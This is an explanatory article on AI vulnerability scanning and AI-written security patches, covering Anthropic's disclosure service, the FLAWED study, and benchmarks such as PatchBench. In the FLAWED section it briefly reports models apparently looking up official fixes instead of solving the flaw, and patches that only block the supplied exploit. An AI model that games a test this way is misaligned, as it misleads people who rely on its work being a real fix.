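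Maintainers can specify which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity. This should prevent some mistakes like the Critical rating for Temporal Server, which the model assigned without information on how much access an attacker would need.

Anthropic had penetration testers, people whom companies hire to attack their systems, assess 97 High and Critical findings from an early version. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, gives the results:

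| Result | Findings |
|---|---|
| Met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure | 85 |
| Real, but repeated a known issue or another finding | 11 |
| Not valid | 1 |

Human review of these 97 findings would have spared maintainers one false report and 11 duplicates. With this scanner, duplicates wasted more time than false reports. The test covered only 48 projects and the highest-rated findings, so other findings may be less reliable. Anthropic warns that the reports can overstate severity or be wrong about what a project is meant to protect against.

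Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as people's and sometimes better. He said that when a report comes with a working exploit, "that's basically job done for an engineer", because the engineer can verify the flaw immediately.

The service gets reports to maintainers sooner, but maintainers have to do the checking that the outside firms would have done. Anthropic therefore intends it for projects that already keep up with verified High and Critical reports. The service mainly accepts established projects that many people depend on, especially those exposed to remote attacks.

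An unchecked report has no 90-day deadline. If the finding is later validated by Anthropic, a 90-day period may start when Anthropic tells the maintainers. Projects can pause the reports or leave the service, so they have some control over the volume.

### Less time to write a fix

Anthropic wrote in May that High or Critical flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. Some maintainers had already asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

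From 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the 90-day deadline with 30 days for High and Critical flaws and 45 days for others. Maintainers who are making progress can get another 14 days. If one person fixed severe flaws one after another and each took two weeks, they could finish only two within 30 days, or three with the extension.

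Two weeks is an average time to a fix, and the work itself may take less, so a team may fix more flaws than that figure suggests. Anthropic also says it will try to agree on a sustainable pace before sending a project many reports. A shorter deadline limits how long users stay exposed to a flaw that an attacker may already know about. But if a project can't meet the deadline, attackers may get the details before users get a fix.

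Companies can fix their own code faster than open-source projects can. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that companies fix their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a disclosure process.

In August Anthropic announced $35 million in Claude credits to help secure open-source software, on top of $4 million it said it had donated directly to security organisations. The credits pay for the use of a model but not for maintainers' time, so how much they help clear the backlog depends on how much of the fixing a model can do.

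### The dispute over AI-written fixes

In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published a study called FLAWED, in which only about a quarter of AI-written fixes were fully correct. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the study and found that 86% of the fixes it counted blocked the attack, which is a different measure from full correctness.

For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six serious flaws in software such as Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. The projects disclosed all six between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The researchers also chose flaws that were hard to fix. Each official fix changed several files, functions or paths through the code.

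They gave the flaws to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model made 20 attempts at each flaw with every combination of nine prompts and three working environments, for a total of 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports the results for the other 6,080:

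| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

In the photo program, for example, the proof of concept gives the caption length as 5,000 bytes, and the correct fix rejects anything over 100. A patch that rejects only captions over 1,000 bytes stops the proof of concept, but an attacker can still exploit the flaw with a length of 500. A patch that rejects captions over 50 bytes fixes the flaw but also rejects harmless photos with captions of 51 to 100 bytes.

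More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were still fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, the flaw let an attacker's text reach a component that could run it as code. Both models often tried to disable certain characters in the text. The better fix replaces the component with a restricted one, so an overlooked character can do no harm.

In its review, Trail of Bits objected to the conditions of the test, according to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Some prompts contained instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test the work, and the models used default reasoning settings instead of the highest ones. Trail of Bits counted 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) that blocked the supplied exploit.

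That figure is an upper bound on complete fixes among those patches. Every complete fix must block the exploit, but an incomplete one can block it too, like the patch that rejects captions over 1,000. Trail of Bits calls the figure far too generous as a measure of full repair.

The misleading prompts explain only part of the low score. The share of fully correct patches rose from 26% to 31% with correct information about the flaw and its fix, and fell to 15% with incorrect information. The restrictions on testing and the default settings may have mattered more, but these percentages don't measure their effects.

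The grading is another weak point. The models differed in how they graded their own work, so the researchers had both models grade each patch and averaged the two results. The model that wrote the patch graded it in a fresh session. People examined cases where the models disagreed, but this would miss any mistake that both models made. Running an exploit is a more objective test, although it covers only one way to attack the flaw.

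The study also didn't measure how often people's fixes succeed. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* points out that the first human fix was faulty in both projects where readers can check it using the paper. Two cases are too few to establish how often people fail, but FLAWED used each project's official fix as its standard, which may hide earlier failed attempts.

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticises the paper for arithmetic errors and for overlooking earlier research, including a patching benchmark from Meta. These criticisms are reasons to treat the results with care, but they don't provide a better estimate. Hussain also reports that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, whose fixes the paper criticises, and that the paper's three authors all worked at Trail of Bits immediately before joining 1Password.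 Hussain used to work at Trail of Bits too.

1Password revised its account on 26 October and accepted that its constraints may have limited the models' performance. It has published all 6,480 patches and its software, so others can regrade the patches.

Two tests with more flaws than FLAWED show higher success rates. One of them, *PatchBench* (2026), contains 213 flaws from 32 C and C++ projects. It alters the code so that a model can't simply recall the published fix, and it checks patches with more than a single proof of concept. The extra checks matter because AI patches can stop a crash without fixing the bug, and benchmarks often miss the difference, according to *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026). The best agent fixed 59% of the flaws, according to Wheeler.

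Together, the agents fixed 146 of the 213, about 20 more than the best one alone, and none could fix the other 67. Using several agents can therefore help with fixing flaws as well as finding them, though some of the gain may come from having more attempts.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* measured progress on a single set of 63 flaws. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly fixed 33 of them in the 2025 test. By early 2026 the best combination of model and agent fixed about 45.

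| Test | What a successful patch had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FLAWED | Fix a complex flaw fully and change nothing else | 26% of patches |
| Trail of Bits' review of FLAWED | Block the supplied exploit | 86% of patches |
| *PatchBench* | Fix the flaw beyond the example input and keep the program working | 59% of flaws, best agent |
| Team Atlanta | Fix the flaw correctly | About 71% of flaws, best combination |

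In FLAWED, one attempt at a patch and its automated checks cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a success rate of 26%, a fully correct patch costs about $10 in model fees. An expert still has to pick out the correct patch from roughly four. Mierczuk and colleagues, quoted by Wheeler, argue that this takes at least as much understanding as writing a good fix for the same flaw.

That argument is strongest for complex flaws. Many others, such as the missing length check in the photo program, need a change to only a line or two, and Wheeler considers AI especially good at fixing these once somebody has identified the problem. A maintainer can review a one-line fix quickly, but still has to confirm that the same mistake doesn't appear elsewhere in the program.
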